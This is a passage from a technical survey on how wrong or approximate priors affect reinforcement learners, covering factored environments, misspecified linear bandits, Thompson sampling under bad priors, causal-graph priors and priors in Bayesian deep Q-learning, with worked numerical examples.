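| Hopper (one-legged robot) | reflection | 1 million | learned fastest, but the ordinary learner finished slightly higher |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | four-fold symmetry of the legs | 1 million | learned fastest and finished highest |
| Swimmer | reflection | 1 million | finished slightly below the strict and approximate learners |
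| Fetch Reach (arm moves to a point) | any rotation in space | 30,000 | about the same as the strict learner |
| UR5e Reach (arm also matches an orientation) | any rotation in space | 500,000 | finished highest, while strictly equivariant learning became unstable or failed |

In Swimmer the symmetry is nearly exact, so a gate has little to correct and strict equivariance works better. In UR5e Reach the symmetry is far from exact, and the gated learner did well by relying mostly on its unconstrained networks. Chang and colleagues report these results as learning curves, which show how the methods rank but not precisely how many samples they save.

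The designer still needs a rough idea of how often the symmetry fails. On Ant, the method worked best when it flagged only rare outliers, but on Fetch Reach it worked better when it flagged a large share of the state-action pairs. The method also takes more computing time because it trains two predictors and at least one gate in addition to the usual networks. All the tests used positions and speeds as inputs, and extending the method to camera images is future work.

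The gate offers little benefit when the symmetry fails almost everywhere, and Chang and colleagues give gravity as an example. Lifting a weight becomes a different task when the arm is tipped onto its side, so a learner that assumes symmetry under every rotation in space will use its unconstrained networks nearly all the time. It would be better to assume symmetry only under rotations about the vertical axis, which do not change the direction of gravity.

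## Assuming that few variables or features matter

Most machines have many parts, but each part directly affects only a few others. *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) gives the example of a long production line in which only neighbouring machines can influence a machine over a single time step. An engineer can know this without knowing any equations, and the line need not have any symmetry. Another common assumption is that a few measurements, such as a product's price and weight, are enough to predict how well an action will turn out. Both assumptions leave the learner with far fewer unknowns. But when they are slightly wrong, the learner's errors can be much larger than the error in the assumption, and more data may not reduce them.

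### Environments made of separate variables

A decision process is *factored* if its state consists of separate variables and the next value of each variable depends on only a few of them, called its parents, and on the action. The transition probability is then a product with one factor per variable:

$$P(s'\mid s,a) = \prod_i P_i\big(s'_i \mid s_{\mathrm{pa}(i)},\,a\big)$$

Here $s_{\mathrm{pa}(i)}$ contains the current values of variable $i$'s parents. A graph with an arrow from each parent to each variable it affects shows the whole structure.

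An environment with 20 on/off variables has $2^{20}$ states, or about a million. With 4 actions, an ordinary transition table has about 4.2 million rows, each with a probability for every one of the million possible next states. If each variable's next value depends on the action and only 3 variables, called its parents, the parents can take 8 combinations of values, so the learner needs $8 \times 4 = 32$ probabilities per variable and 640 in total. Each time step provides an observation for all 20 variables, so if every combination of parent values and action comes up equally often, 32,000 steps give about 1,000 observations for each probability. That is enough to estimate each one with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points.

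Osband and Van Roy proved that in a factored environment, where each variable depends on only a few others, a learner's regret (the reward it loses while learning) can grow with the number of parameters that describe the environment instead of the number of states. Both of their algorithms need to be given the graph of which variables affect which. They also need a way to compute a good policy for the environment, which can take exponentially long even when the environment has a short description.

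*Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) further reduces the data needed by using each sample to learn about several variables. One of its test environments has three state variables and an action, each with five possible values, which makes 625 state-action pairs. Two of the variables depend only on their own previous values, and the third depends on its previous value and the action. The learner has to test 25 combinations for the third variable, and the same samples can cover the five values of each of the other two, so it needs to sample only 25 of the 625 pairs.

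### What a missing dependency does

Suppose a packaging machine jams much more often in humid weather and slightly more often at high speed. The chances of a jam in any given hour are:

| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 5% | 10% |
| Humid | 35% | 40% |

The designer of the graph includes an arrow from speed to jams but forgets the one from humidity. Half of all hours are humid. During data collection, a cautious operator ran the machine fast in 90% of dry hours and 10% of humid ones. The fast hours were therefore mostly dry, with a jam rate of 13%, and the slow hours were mostly humid, with a jam rate of 32%. A learner that uses this graph concludes that high speed prevents jams, when it causes them. More data from the same operator only bring its estimates closer to 13% and 32%.

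The mistake can persist even after the learner takes control of the machine. If the learner runs it fast in all weather, the jam rate rises to 25%. Running slowly all the time would reduce jams to 20%, but the learner expects 32% at low speed, so it has no reason to slow down. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) analyses steady states of this general kind, where an agent learns with a wrong model and its actions determine what data it gets.

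If the learner chose the speed at random, it would find jam rates of 25% at high speed and 20% at low speed, and so get the direction of the effect right. It would still be wrong about the jam rate on any particular day. The designer could find the missing arrow by checking whether humidity helps predict jams, but only if someone recorded the humidity.

If nobody recorded humidity, it is a *hidden confounder*, an unobserved cause of both the actions in the data and their results. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) points out that a transition model learned from such data reflects correlations produced by the hidden variable, which can differ from the effects of the actions. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) classifies this as a structural bias, which does not depend on the amount of data. *Benchmarks for Reinforcement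 Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators* (2024) separates this problem from simple lack of information by hiding one state variable at a time from two learners, one that collected its own data and one that used data from an agent that had seen every variable. Some variables mattered more to the second learner, apparently because the agent had used them to choose its actions.

### Choosing how much to leave out

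Designers sometimes leave out a dependency because it is weak. Lu and colleagues do this for a wind farm with a battery, where the state consists of the wind power, the electricity price and the battery's charge. Wind power can influence the price at the next time step, but the current price is a much better predictor, so their model predicts the next price from the current one alone.

They show that the error in the learned Q-values is at most

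$$\varepsilon + \frac{\gamma\,\Delta_P}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\Delta_R}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\Delta_P$ and $\Delta_R$ measure how far the factored transitions and rewards are from the true ones. More data reduce only $\varepsilon$. Lu and colleagues define $\Delta_P$ as the largest error in the probability of any single next state. This definition seems too weak, because with a million possible next states, tiny errors in each can add up to a large one. The bound is safe if $\Delta_P$ is the L1 distance, which adds up the errors.

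The error in the transitions comes from missing parents, as in the packaging example, and from ignored correlations between variables that change together. If a power cut stops two machines at once, a model that treats their failures as independent can have the right failure rate for each machine and still badly underestimate the chance that both stop.

Lu and colleagues compared three models in a test with four variables that were not truly separable. One treated each variable as a separate component, another used two components, and the third did not factor the environment. The fully separated model was the most accurate with little data, the two-component model overtook it with more, and the unfactored model was best with a great deal. On the wind farm, a factored learner with a practical amount of data (60,000 points, or about a year's worth) reduced penalty costs by 19.3% compared with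 an unfactored learner, which had to estimate about 10,000 state-action pairs from the same amount.

A designer can therefore start with few dependencies and add more as data accumulate, which turns a hard prior into a soft one. Guarantees that take the graph as given do not account for such additions. For example, *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) calculates a lower bound on a policy's performance after any number of samples, but the bound covers only errors in the estimated probabilities, not dependencies missing from the graph.

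### Leaving out interactions between actions

A doctor who can give or withhold each of 10 drugs has 1,024 possible treatments. *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Tang, Makar and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the Q-value of a treatment is a sum with one term for each drug. This leaves only 11 unknowns for each patient state, but it rules out interactions between drugs.

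In a two-drug version of their example, each drug alone has a value of 1 and the two together have a value of $2 + \beta$, where $\beta$ is the interaction. The table shows the result of fitting a sum to equal amounts of data on all four treatments.

| Treatment | True value, $\beta = -0.5$ | Fitted value | True value, $\beta = -1.5$ | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither drug | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.375 |
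| One drug | 1 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Both drugs | 1.5 | 1.625 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

All the fitted values are wrong in both cases. With the weaker interaction, the learner still correctly prescribes both drugs. With the stronger one, it prescribes both when a single drug would be better, and no amount of data will change its choice. In this example, the learner chooses correctly whenever $\beta$ is at least $-1$.

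In tests on simulators and real clinical records, Tang and colleagues found that when data were limited, their method did better than one that learns a separate value for every combination, even where the assumption was not exactly true. The clinical results are less certain because nobody treated patients with the learned policy. A designer who knows which drugs interact strongly can check the assumption before using it.

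### Values that are nearly linear in known features

The sum over drugs is a simple case of a linear model. More generally, a designer describes each action by a vector $a$ of $d$ numbers, called *features*, and assumes that its average reward is

$$\mu_a = a\cdot\theta + \Delta_a,\qquad |\Delta_a| \le \varepsilon$$

The learner knows the features but not the weights $\theta$. The term $\Delta_a$ is the part of the reward that no choice of weights can fit. If $\varepsilon$ is zero and the rewards have no noise, the learner can try $d$ well-chosen actions, compute all the weights from their rewards, and then calculate the rewards of all the other actions, even if there are trillions.

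A small $\varepsilon$ can cause a much larger loss. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) studied tasks of $H$ steps in which the total reward is between 0 and 1. It showed that the learner may need a number of attempts that grows exponentially with $H$, even if linear functions of the features approximate the Q-function of every policy with an error of order $\sqrt{H/d}$.

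The problem is like searching a tree that splits in two at every step and has a reward at only one endpoint. With 20 steps, there are about a million endpoints. The result holds even if the learner knows all the transitions. Du and colleagues also showed that the learner can need exponentially many attempts when the best policy is exactly linear in the features.

### Why the features give so little help

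The proof relies on the fact that at most $d$ vectors in a $d$-dimensional space can all be exactly perpendicular to each other, but exponentially more can be nearly perpendicular. In 1,000 dimensions, for example, a set of more than 30 trillion vectors of length 1 can have a dot product between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ for every pair.

*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) uses this fact in a simpler setting, where the learner makes a single choice and observes rewards without noise. Suppose each action has one of these 30 trillion vectors as its features. One action has a reward of 0.02 and all the others have a reward of zero. If $\theta$ is 0.02 times the rewarded action's vector, the linear model predicts exactly 0.02 for that action and between $-0.01$ and $0.01$ for each of the others. The features are therefore accurate to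 within $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

The learner cannot use them, because it does not know which action's vector to put into $\theta$. A wrong action earns 0, which rules out only that action. To guarantee an action less than 0.02 below the best, the learner needs about 18 trillion tries on average. The same formula gives about 530,000 tries if the learner accepts a loss of 0.03, and 1,200 if it accepts 0.04.

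Random feature vectors have a reasonable chance of working in this example, so the vectors are not especially contrived. The rewards are much stranger, because only one action in trillions is any good and the rewards of the others give no clue to which one it is.

### What a learner can guarantee

Lattimore and colleagues also proved a positive result. For any set of features, the learner can find an action within about $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ of the best, and the number of actions it has to try does not depend on how many there are. The method has four steps:

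1. Choose a small set of actions whose features are well spread out, and give each action a weight $\rho(a)$. To measure the spread, define the matrix $G = \sum_a \rho(a)\,aa^\top$. The number $b^\top G^{-1}b$ is large if an action $b$ lies in a direction that the chosen actions barely cover. A theorem that Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 shows that some choice of weights keeps this number at or below $d$ for every action. If the limit is relaxed to $2d$, about $4d\log\log d + 16$ actions are enough.
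2. Try each chosen action and observe its reward.
3. Fit the weights $\hat\theta$ by least squares, counting each action in proportion to $\rho(a)$.
4. Pick the action with the highest predicted reward.

The fit is wrong only because of the terms $\Delta_a$, the parts of the rewards that the features cannot explain. For any action $b$, they shift the prediction by

$$b\cdot(\hat\theta-\theta) = \sum_a \rho(a)\,\Delta_a\,b^\top G^{-1}a$$

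Each $\Delta_a$ is at most $\varepsilon$ in size, so the shift is at most $\varepsilon$ times the weighted average of $|b^\top G^{-1}a|$. An average of absolute values is never larger than the square root of the average of the squares, which here equals $\sqrt{b^\top G^{-1}b}$. The well-spread set keeps this below $\sqrt{2d}$. The reward of $b$ can itself differ from the linear model by another $\varepsilon$, so the total prediction error is at most

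$$\varepsilon\big(1+\sqrt{2d}\big)$$

As with an approximate model, the learner loses at most twice this amount.

With $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the method needs about 7,700 tries rather than 18 trillion, but it only guarantees an action within 0.92 of the best, which is almost worthless if rewards run from 0 to 1. With 10 features of the same accuracy, about 50 tries guarantee an action within 0.11. Even if using only 10 features raised $\varepsilon$ to 0.05, the guarantee would be 0.55, still better than with 1,000 more accurate features. These are worst-case figures, and the actual loss may be far smaller. For losses between 0.04 and 0.92, the two results also leave a wide range of possible values for the number of tries that the hardest feature sets require.

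With noisy rewards, the learner has to repeat its tries to average out the noise, but the factor $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ remains. When decisions have long-term consequences, the loss can be larger still. Lattimore and colleagues apply the same method to Q-values, using a generative model, and obtain a policy whose loss is at most of order

$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt d}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The number of samples does not depend on the number of states. However, at $\gamma = 0.99$ and $d = 1{,}000$, keeping the loss to 1 on a scale of 100 requires features accurate to about 0.000003, ignoring constants. Lattimore and colleagues believe that the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ cannot be improved.

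### Why ordinary prediction is easier

Linear models with small errors work well in supervised learning, where a program learns to predict answers from labelled examples. The usual goal is a low average error on examples from the same source as the training data. Lattimore and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, least squares with $n$ random examples has an average squared error of order $d/n + \varepsilon^2$. With enough examples, the typical error is therefore about $\varepsilon$, without the factor $\sqrt d$.

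In the example with 30 trillion actions, a program that always predicts a reward of 0 is wrong about only one of them, so its average error is almost zero. But that one action is the best action, which the learner has to find. Choosing the action with the highest predicted reward also tends to select actions that the model overrates, so a model with small average errors can still lead to a bad choice.

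### When the learner can do better

A model is *sparse* if only a few features matter, meaning that only $s$ of the $d$ weights in $\theta$ are nonzero. Dong and Yang (2023), in *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?*, found that sparsity can help, though Lattimore and colleagues had doubted that it would help much. The learner doesn't need to know which features matter. It considers every set of $s$ features with a grid of possible weights, then repeatedly tries an action on which two candidates disagree and discards one of them.

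This method reduces the loss to the order of $\varepsilon$, with no factor of $\sqrt d$, but the number of tries grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^s$ times the number of possible feature sets. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 1,000 features, this is about 5 billion tries if 2 features are relevant and 170 trillion if 3 are, ignoring constants. If the learner accepts a loss of order $\varepsilon\sqrt s$, the 5 billion falls to about a million. Dong and Yang also proved that some exponential growth with $s$ is unavoidable for losses that small, so sparsity helps most when very few features matter.

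Sharing features between tasks helps less with this problem. *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Linear Bandits and Linear RL* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that faces many tasks whose weights lie in the same small, unknown subspace. Learning the tasks together reduces the regret due to noise, but the misspecification error is still multiplied by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the original number of features and not the smaller dimension of the subspace. The factor also appears in recent work, such as the regret bound in *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026).

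Some kinds of smooth reward allow a better result. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (2026) studies learners that use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two actions are. Under certain conditions on the kernel, it removes the extra factor, so the learner loses only about $\varepsilon$ per step to misspecification, up to logarithmic factors. The improvement depends on approximating the reward separately in small regions. In the example with 30 trillion actions, any two feature vectors are at least a distance of 1 apart, so no action has close neighbours to learn from.

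### Wrong values that still rank actions correctly

Errors in a learner's value estimates matter only if they change its choices. If the best action's value exceeds every other action's by more than twice the largest prediction error, the learner will pick it. With 1,000 features and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the worst-case guarantee requires a gap of 0.92, which few real tasks have.

*No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces this requirement with one that allows larger errors for worse actions. If an action is worse than the best by a gap $r$, its linear value may be wrong by at most $\rho r$, where $\rho$ is less than 1. The linear model therefore never assigns a worse action a higher value than the best one. When $\rho$ is at most of order $1/\sqrt d$, the algorithm's regret grows only with the square root of time, so the average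 loss per step goes to zero. With 1,000 features, $1/\sqrt d$ is about 0.03, so an action that is 10 worse than the best could have an error of about 0.3, ignoring constants. However, the linear model must be exactly right about the best action, where the gap is zero, and a designer would rarely have grounds to assume this before learning which action is best.

*Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) shows that even errors larger than the gap can be harmless. In its example, two actions have a single feature each, with values 3 and 1, and true rewards of 20 and 18. The linear model predicts $3\theta$ and $\theta$, so it would fit the first action exactly with $\theta \approx 6.7$ and the second with $\theta = 18$. Least squares gives a $\theta$ between these two numbers, however often the learner tries each action. The model therefore always predicts a higher reward for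 the first action, which is correct, even though the best linear fit is off by 8.5 and the true rewards differ by only 2.

This success depends on the features favouring the right action. If the true rewards were 18 and 20, least squares would give a $\theta$ between 6 and 20. The learner would still prefer the first action, even though the second would now be better, and more data would not correct the mistake.

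Banerjee and Gopalan give an exact test for larger problems. With $d$ features, each set of $d$ actions whose features determine $\theta$ has one weight vector that fits its rewards perfectly. If all of these weight vectors rank the truly best action first, then every least-squares fit does too, and two standard algorithms have regret that grows with the square root of time. The paper extends the idea to a common method for learning Q-values. This helps explain why reinforcement learning often works with inaccurate value estimates. However, a designer cannot run the test in advance because it requires the true rewards.

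A learner can instead test whether the rewards are linear and, if they are not, learn each action's reward separately. Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, designed an algorithm that does this. It keeps the advantage of the linear model when the model is exact, and avoids lasting losses when many actions deviate from it. But Ghosh and colleagues proved that any algorithm with the best possible regret in the exactly linear case must keep losing reward in some cases where only a few actions deviate. A learner that relies on the linear model to avoid trying most actions has little chance of noticing that one of them is much better than predicted.

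## Priors as probabilities over possible environments

A designer who is unsure whether an assumption holds can treat it as one possibility among several. In Bayesian reinforcement learning, the designer assigns a probability to each environment the learner might be in, and the learner revises these probabilities as it collects data. Data can correct a wrong prior only if the true environment starts with a probability above zero, the learner takes actions that reveal it, and the task lasts long enough.

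### How the learner updates its beliefs

Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between a left and a right lever, and each pull pays either 1 or nothing. The right lever pays 60% of the time. The designer considers two possible environments. The left lever always pays in environment A and pays half the time in environment B. A is the true environment, but the designer gives it a probability of only 10%.

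Bayes' rule updates the odds by multiplying them by how much better one environment predicted the data than the other:

$$\frac{P(A\mid \text{data})}{P(B\mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(\text{data}\mid A)}{P(\text{data}\mid B)}$$

The left lever always pays out in A and has a 50% chance of paying out in B, so a payout from it doubles the odds of A. Pulling the right lever leaves the odds unchanged, because its outcomes have the same probabilities in both environments.

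*Posterior sampling*, called Thompson sampling in bandits, uses these beliefs to choose actions:

1. Draw one environment at random, according to the current probabilities.
2. Take the action that is best in that environment.
3. Observe the reward.
4. Update the probabilities and start again.

At first the learner draws B 90% of the time, pulls the right lever and learns nothing about the left one. It takes about ten pulls on average to draw A and try the left lever, which pays. The odds of A rise from 1:9 to 2:9, so the learner now draws A 18% of the time. Two more payouts raise this to 47%, and a fourth raises it to 64%. As the learner's belief in A grows, it pulls the left lever more often and gathers evidence faster. In a task with many states, the learner draws a complete transition table, computes the best policy for it and follows that policy for a whole episode before updating.

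### When data can correct a wrong prior

Now suppose the prior gives A a probability of one in a million. Twenty payouts from the left lever multiply its odds by $2^{20}$, or about 1.05 million, which makes A slightly more likely than B. Twenty informative trials are enough to correct an extremely bad prior. If the designer had given A a probability of exactly zero, no number of payouts would raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability and zero times any number is still zero.

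However, the prior also affects which lever the learner pulls. Posterior sampling tries the left lever only when it draws A, which at first happens once in a million pulls. Each payout halves the average wait, so the 20 trials take about 2 million pulls in total, and the learner loses 0.4 on nearly all of them. A learner that always picks the lever with the higher expected reward does even worse. It expects 0.5 from the left lever and 0.6 from the right, so it never pulls the left one.

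A *Bayes-optimal* learner also considers what it would learn from a pull. If B is true, each pull of the left lever loses 0.1 in expected reward, and the first failure, after two pulls on average, rules out A, so the test loses about 0.2 in total. If A is true, the test gains 0.4 for every remaining pull, but the prior gives A only a one-in-a-million chance. The test is therefore worthwhile only if more than about 500,000 pulls remain. In a shorter task, a learner that reasons perfectly from this prior will not run the test, so if A is true, it will never find out.

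*On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) derives the worst-case regret of posterior sampling with two actions and two possible environments, when no single observation can settle which environment is true. If the true environment has a small prior probability $p$, regret after $T$ steps is at most of order $\sqrt{T/p}$, and an example in the paper reaches this limit. In that example, as with the two levers, one action gives the same reward in both environments, and the informative action looks worse under the wrong environment. With $p$ at one in a million, the average loss per step could take about 100 million steps to fall to 0.1, ignoring constants. If $p$ is close to 1, the limit is of order $\sqrt{(1-p)T}$, so a good prior greatly reduces the lost reward.

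Their proof relies on the average of $1/p$ over the random rewards staying constant as the learner updates, whatever actions it takes. Misleading data therefore have at most a one-in-ten chance of ever cutting the true environment's probability to a tenth of its starting value. This means a bad prior does harm mainly by making the learner wait a long time for informative trials, and misleading data rarely add much to that harm.

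In less difficult problems, the prior's influence does fade as data accumulates. *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026) tested posterior sampling with four families of prior, including heavy-tailed and skewed ones. Regret grew at the same long-run rate with all four, but early results varied more with the less regular priors.

### A prior that discourages its own test

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed a prior that gives the true environment some probability but can keep an agent from ever discovering it. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that gives some probability to every computable environment and maximises its expected reward. Their *dogmatic prior* gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows one arbitrarily chosen policy, but never gives reward again once the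 agent deviates from it.

While the agent follows the prescribed policy, the punishing environment predicts the same observations as the rest of the prior, so the environment's probability never changes. Suppose that probability is 91% and values range from 0 to 1. The agent then expects at most 0.09 from any deviation, so it will keep following a policy that earns 0.2 even if another would earn 0.9.

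*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration, such as posterior sampling, can ease the problem. In this example, an agent using posterior sampling would ignore the threat about 9% of the time and might soon discover that it was empty. But if the threat were real, as it is for a robot at the top of a staircase, this exploration could be disastrous.

### What a slightly wrong prior costs in a short task

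A news site that recommends articles to a new visitor may get only a few attempts before the visitor leaves. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, studied short tasks of this kind. Each task's environment comes at random from a true distribution $P$, while the learner uses a different prior $P'$. If mean rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the task lasts $H$ steps, posterior sampling with the wrong prior loses on average at most

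$$2H^2\,\mathrm{TV}(P,P')$$

compared with posterior sampling that has the correct prior. Here TV is the total variation distance. If there are two kinds of visitor, and 30% prefer sport while the prior assumes 31%, the distance is 0.01. Over 10 steps, the loss is then at most 2 out of a possible 10. Over 100 steps the formula gives 200 out of a possible 100, which says nothing. At this distance, the bound already becomes useless at 50 steps.

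The proof applies the side-by-side argument for approximate models to two learners in the same environment. At each step, their beliefs differ on average by at most twice the distance between the priors, and their action probabilities differ by no more than their beliefs. The chance that they ever choose differently is therefore at most $2H$ times the distance. If they do, the learner with the wrong prior loses at most $H$.

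Simchowitz and colleagues used an artificial example to show that the square of $H$ is unavoidable in the worst case. One of 100,000 ordinary actions pays almost 1 and the rest pay almost nothing. An extra action has a 0.1% chance of being the best. Otherwise it pays very little, but the exact amount reveals which ordinary action pays well. A learner with the correct prior occasionally tries the extra action because it might be the best, learns from the payoff which ordinary action to take, and earns almost 1 per step from then on. A learner whose prior leaves out the 0.1% chance never tries the extra action and has to guess among the ordinary ones.

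The two priors differ by only 0.001. On each of the 100 steps, the better-informed learner has a chance of about 0.001 of finding the clue, which then gives it an advantage of 1 on every remaining step. Its expected advantage is about $0.001\times(99+98+\dots+1)$, or 5, compared with the bound of 20. Doubling the length of the task would roughly quadruple this advantage, because the learner would have twice as many chances to find the clue and twice as much time to use it.

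The result also covers other algorithms whose choices change gradually with their beliefs. An algorithm is *n-Monte Carlo* if a change in its beliefs changes its action probabilities by at most $n$ times as much, measured in total variation distance. For these algorithms, the bound becomes $2nH^2\,\mathrm{TV}(P,P')$. Any algorithm that bases each choice on $n$ random draws from its beliefs is $n$-Monte Carlo, and posterior sampling has $n = 1$. A learner that always picks the action with the highest expected reward is not $n$-Monte Carlo for any $n$, because a tiny change in belief can change which action it picks.

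An algorithm with a higher $n$ has a weaker guarantee but may still perform better. Simchowitz and colleagues tested this on tasks with 10 steps, 20 actions and 16 possible sets of rewards. Four of the actions never gave much reward but helped reveal which set applied. Posterior sampling never tried them, even with the correct prior, because they were not the best action in any of the 16 cases. An algorithm called knowledge gradient, which gives actions credit for what they would reveal, did try them. With the correct prior, it collected much more reward than posterior sampling did with any prior. Knowledge gradient's $n$ in this test was 4,600, so its bound becomes useless once the priors are about 0.00001 apart.

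The bound extends almost unchanged to tasks with states, including ones the learner can observe only partly.

### When none of the candidates is true

In these examples, the learner's prior gave the wrong probabilities, but in most of them it still included the true environment. If the true environment is missing, more data may never help. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) analyses what posterior sampling does in that case. One application is a firm that learns about demand while setting prices.

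Suppose the firm can charge 6 or 4 and considers two models of demand. Both assume that raising the price by 1 reduces average weekly sales by 1. The best price is 6 under the strong-demand model and 4 under the weak-demand model. Both models are wrong, because customers are either twice or half as sensitive to price as the models assume. The table shows average weekly sales. Actual sales vary randomly around these averages with a standard deviation of 1.

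| | Sales at a price of 6 | Sales at a price of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong-demand model | 6 | 8 |
| Weak-demand model | 2 | 4 |
| Truth, if customers are twice as sensitive | 3 | 7 |
| Truth, if customers are half as sensitive | 4.5 | 5.5 |

If customers are twice as sensitive to price, the firm's beliefs never settle. At a price of 6 it sells 3, which is closer to the weak-demand prediction, so it becomes more likely to charge 4. At 4 it sells 7, which is closer to the strong-demand prediction, so it becomes more likely to charge 6 again. With these numbers, it charges each price half the time in the long run. A price of 6 brings in 18 a week and a price of 4 brings in 28, so the firm indefinitely earns an average of 5 a week less than it would by always charging 4.

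If customers are half as sensitive, the best price under each model is the one at which that model fits better. The firm eventually settles permanently on one price, depending on early random variation in sales. If it starts with equal probabilities, it has an even chance of settling on 4, which brings in 22 a week, whereas 6 would bring in 27.

Dai and colleagues showed that beliefs also settle if one model fits better at both prices. This does no harm if that model recommends the better price. With many candidate models, Dai and colleagues expect beliefs to settle on one or a few more often than to keep moving among all of them.

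A designer can fix this by adding more demand slopes to the list, but only after suspecting that the slope is wrong. The confidence bounds that safety methods compute from Gaussian processes also depend on assumptions that must hold for the true environment.

### A partial causal graph as the prior

Few experts can write down a probability distribution over transition tables, but many can name some causes and effects. A doctor may know that a drug affects blood pressure without knowing everything else that affects it. *Exploiting Causal Graph Priors with Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2023) turns such partial knowledge into a prior for factored environments, where each variable depends on only a few others. Its algorithm, C-PSRL, needs only some of the arrows in the causal graph, whereas Osband and Van Roy's algorithms need the complete graph.

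The designer supplies the known arrows and a limit on the number of parents per variable. C-PSRL assigns a probability to every set of parents that includes the known ones and stays within the limit. With nine variables and a limit of five parents, there are 382 such sets for each variable if the designer knows none of the parents, and 64 if the designer knows two. At the start of each episode, the algorithm samples a graph, then samples transition probabilities for that graph. It follows the best policy for the resulting environment until the episode ends, then updates its distributions over both graphs and transition probabilities. It can therefore discover arrows that the designer left out.

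Let $m$ be the number of state and action variables, $d$ the number of state variables, $N$ the number of values each can take, $Z$ the limit on parents, and $\eta$ the number of parents the designer supplies for every state variable. After $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, the average regret over environments drawn from the prior is at most of order

$$\Big(H^{5/2}N^{1+Z/2}\,d + \sqrt{H\,2^{\,m-\eta}}\Big)\sqrt K$$

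up to logarithms. The part with $\eta$ is the cost of finding the graph, and each extra known parent halves the number under the square root. The rest is the cost of learning the probabilities once the graph is known. In one of the paper's own experiments, the part with $\eta$ comes to about 113 and the rest to 6.8 million, so the bound hardly depends on how many arrows the designer knows. A standard bound for posterior sampling without any graph gives about 2,300 for the same problem. The theory is therefore too loose to explain C-PSRL's results on problems this small.

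That experiment used randomly generated environments with nine on/off variables and two known parents per state variable. Over 500 episodes, C-PSRL had much lower regret than posterior sampling without a graph, and nearly as little as a version given the whole graph. Mutti and colleagues also tested a simulated taxi that must collect and deliver a passenger. Both C-PSRL and ordinary posterior sampling found a good policy on a three-by-three grid. On a five-by-five grid, C-PSRL still did, but ordinary posterior sampling was losing reward at a steady rate after 400 episodes.

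All of this assumes that the supplied arrows are correct and there are no hidden confounders. A false arrow may only waste some data, because the learner can learn that the supposed parent has no effect. But if a variable has five true parents and the limit is five, a false arrow takes the place of a true one, and the prior gives the true graph zero probability. Mutti and colleagues leave the effect of a wrong prior to future work.

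### Wrong priors in deep Q-learning

Deep Q-learning uses a neural network to represent the Q-function. A Bayesian version keeps a probability distribution over the network's weights, which requires a prior over the weights and a *likelihood*, an assumption about how prediction errors are distributed. Each error is the difference between $Q(s,a)$ and the sum of the observed reward and the discounted value of the next state. Designers rarely know in advance what weights a good network will have, so they usually assume normal distributions for both the prior and the likelihood.

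van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, checked these assumptions by changing the *temperature* of the learner's beliefs. A temperature of 1 leaves the beliefs as Bayes' rule gives them. Lower temperatures concentrate them on the best-fitting weights, so the learner understates its uncertainty, and a temperature of 0 amounts to searching for the best fit alone. If the prior and the likelihood were right, a temperature of 1 should work best.

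They trained agents at five temperatures on four MinAtar games (simplified Atari games), with 50 random seeds. Lower temperatures led to higher scores, even in Breakout, where they had tuned the agent at a temperature of 1. Best-fit agents also did better in Deep Sea, a test of exploration, where understating uncertainty should hurt performance.

To test whether the prior caused the problem, they examined the weights of networks trained on 18 other environments. Extreme weights were more common than they would be under a normal distribution, and a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, fitted much better. Switching to a Laplace prior improved scores at a temperature of 1 without any retuning. A prior fitted to the weights of the trained networks improved them further and almost eliminated the difference between temperatures in three of the four games. Neither change had much effect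 at a temperature of 0. This is fairly strong evidence that the usual prior causes part of the problem.

The likelihood was also wrong. Statistical tests rejected the normal distribution in all 19 environments tested, along with the logistic distribution that some researchers prefer. The shape of the errors varied so much between environments that a single formula is unlikely to fit them all.

van der Vaart and colleagues then gave new agents a likelihood fitted to the errors of an agent that had already learned the same game, which a real learner would not have. A temperature of 1 now beat a temperature of 0 in three games, but the agents learned nothing in the fourth. All of them scored well below agents that combined the fitted prior with the usual, incorrect likelihood. The probable reason is that the realistic likelihood has a very sharp peak, which makes it hard to train a network with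 it, especially early on when errors are large. A more accurate assumption can therefore give worse results if the learning algorithm cannot use it well.

### Priors learned from earlier tasks

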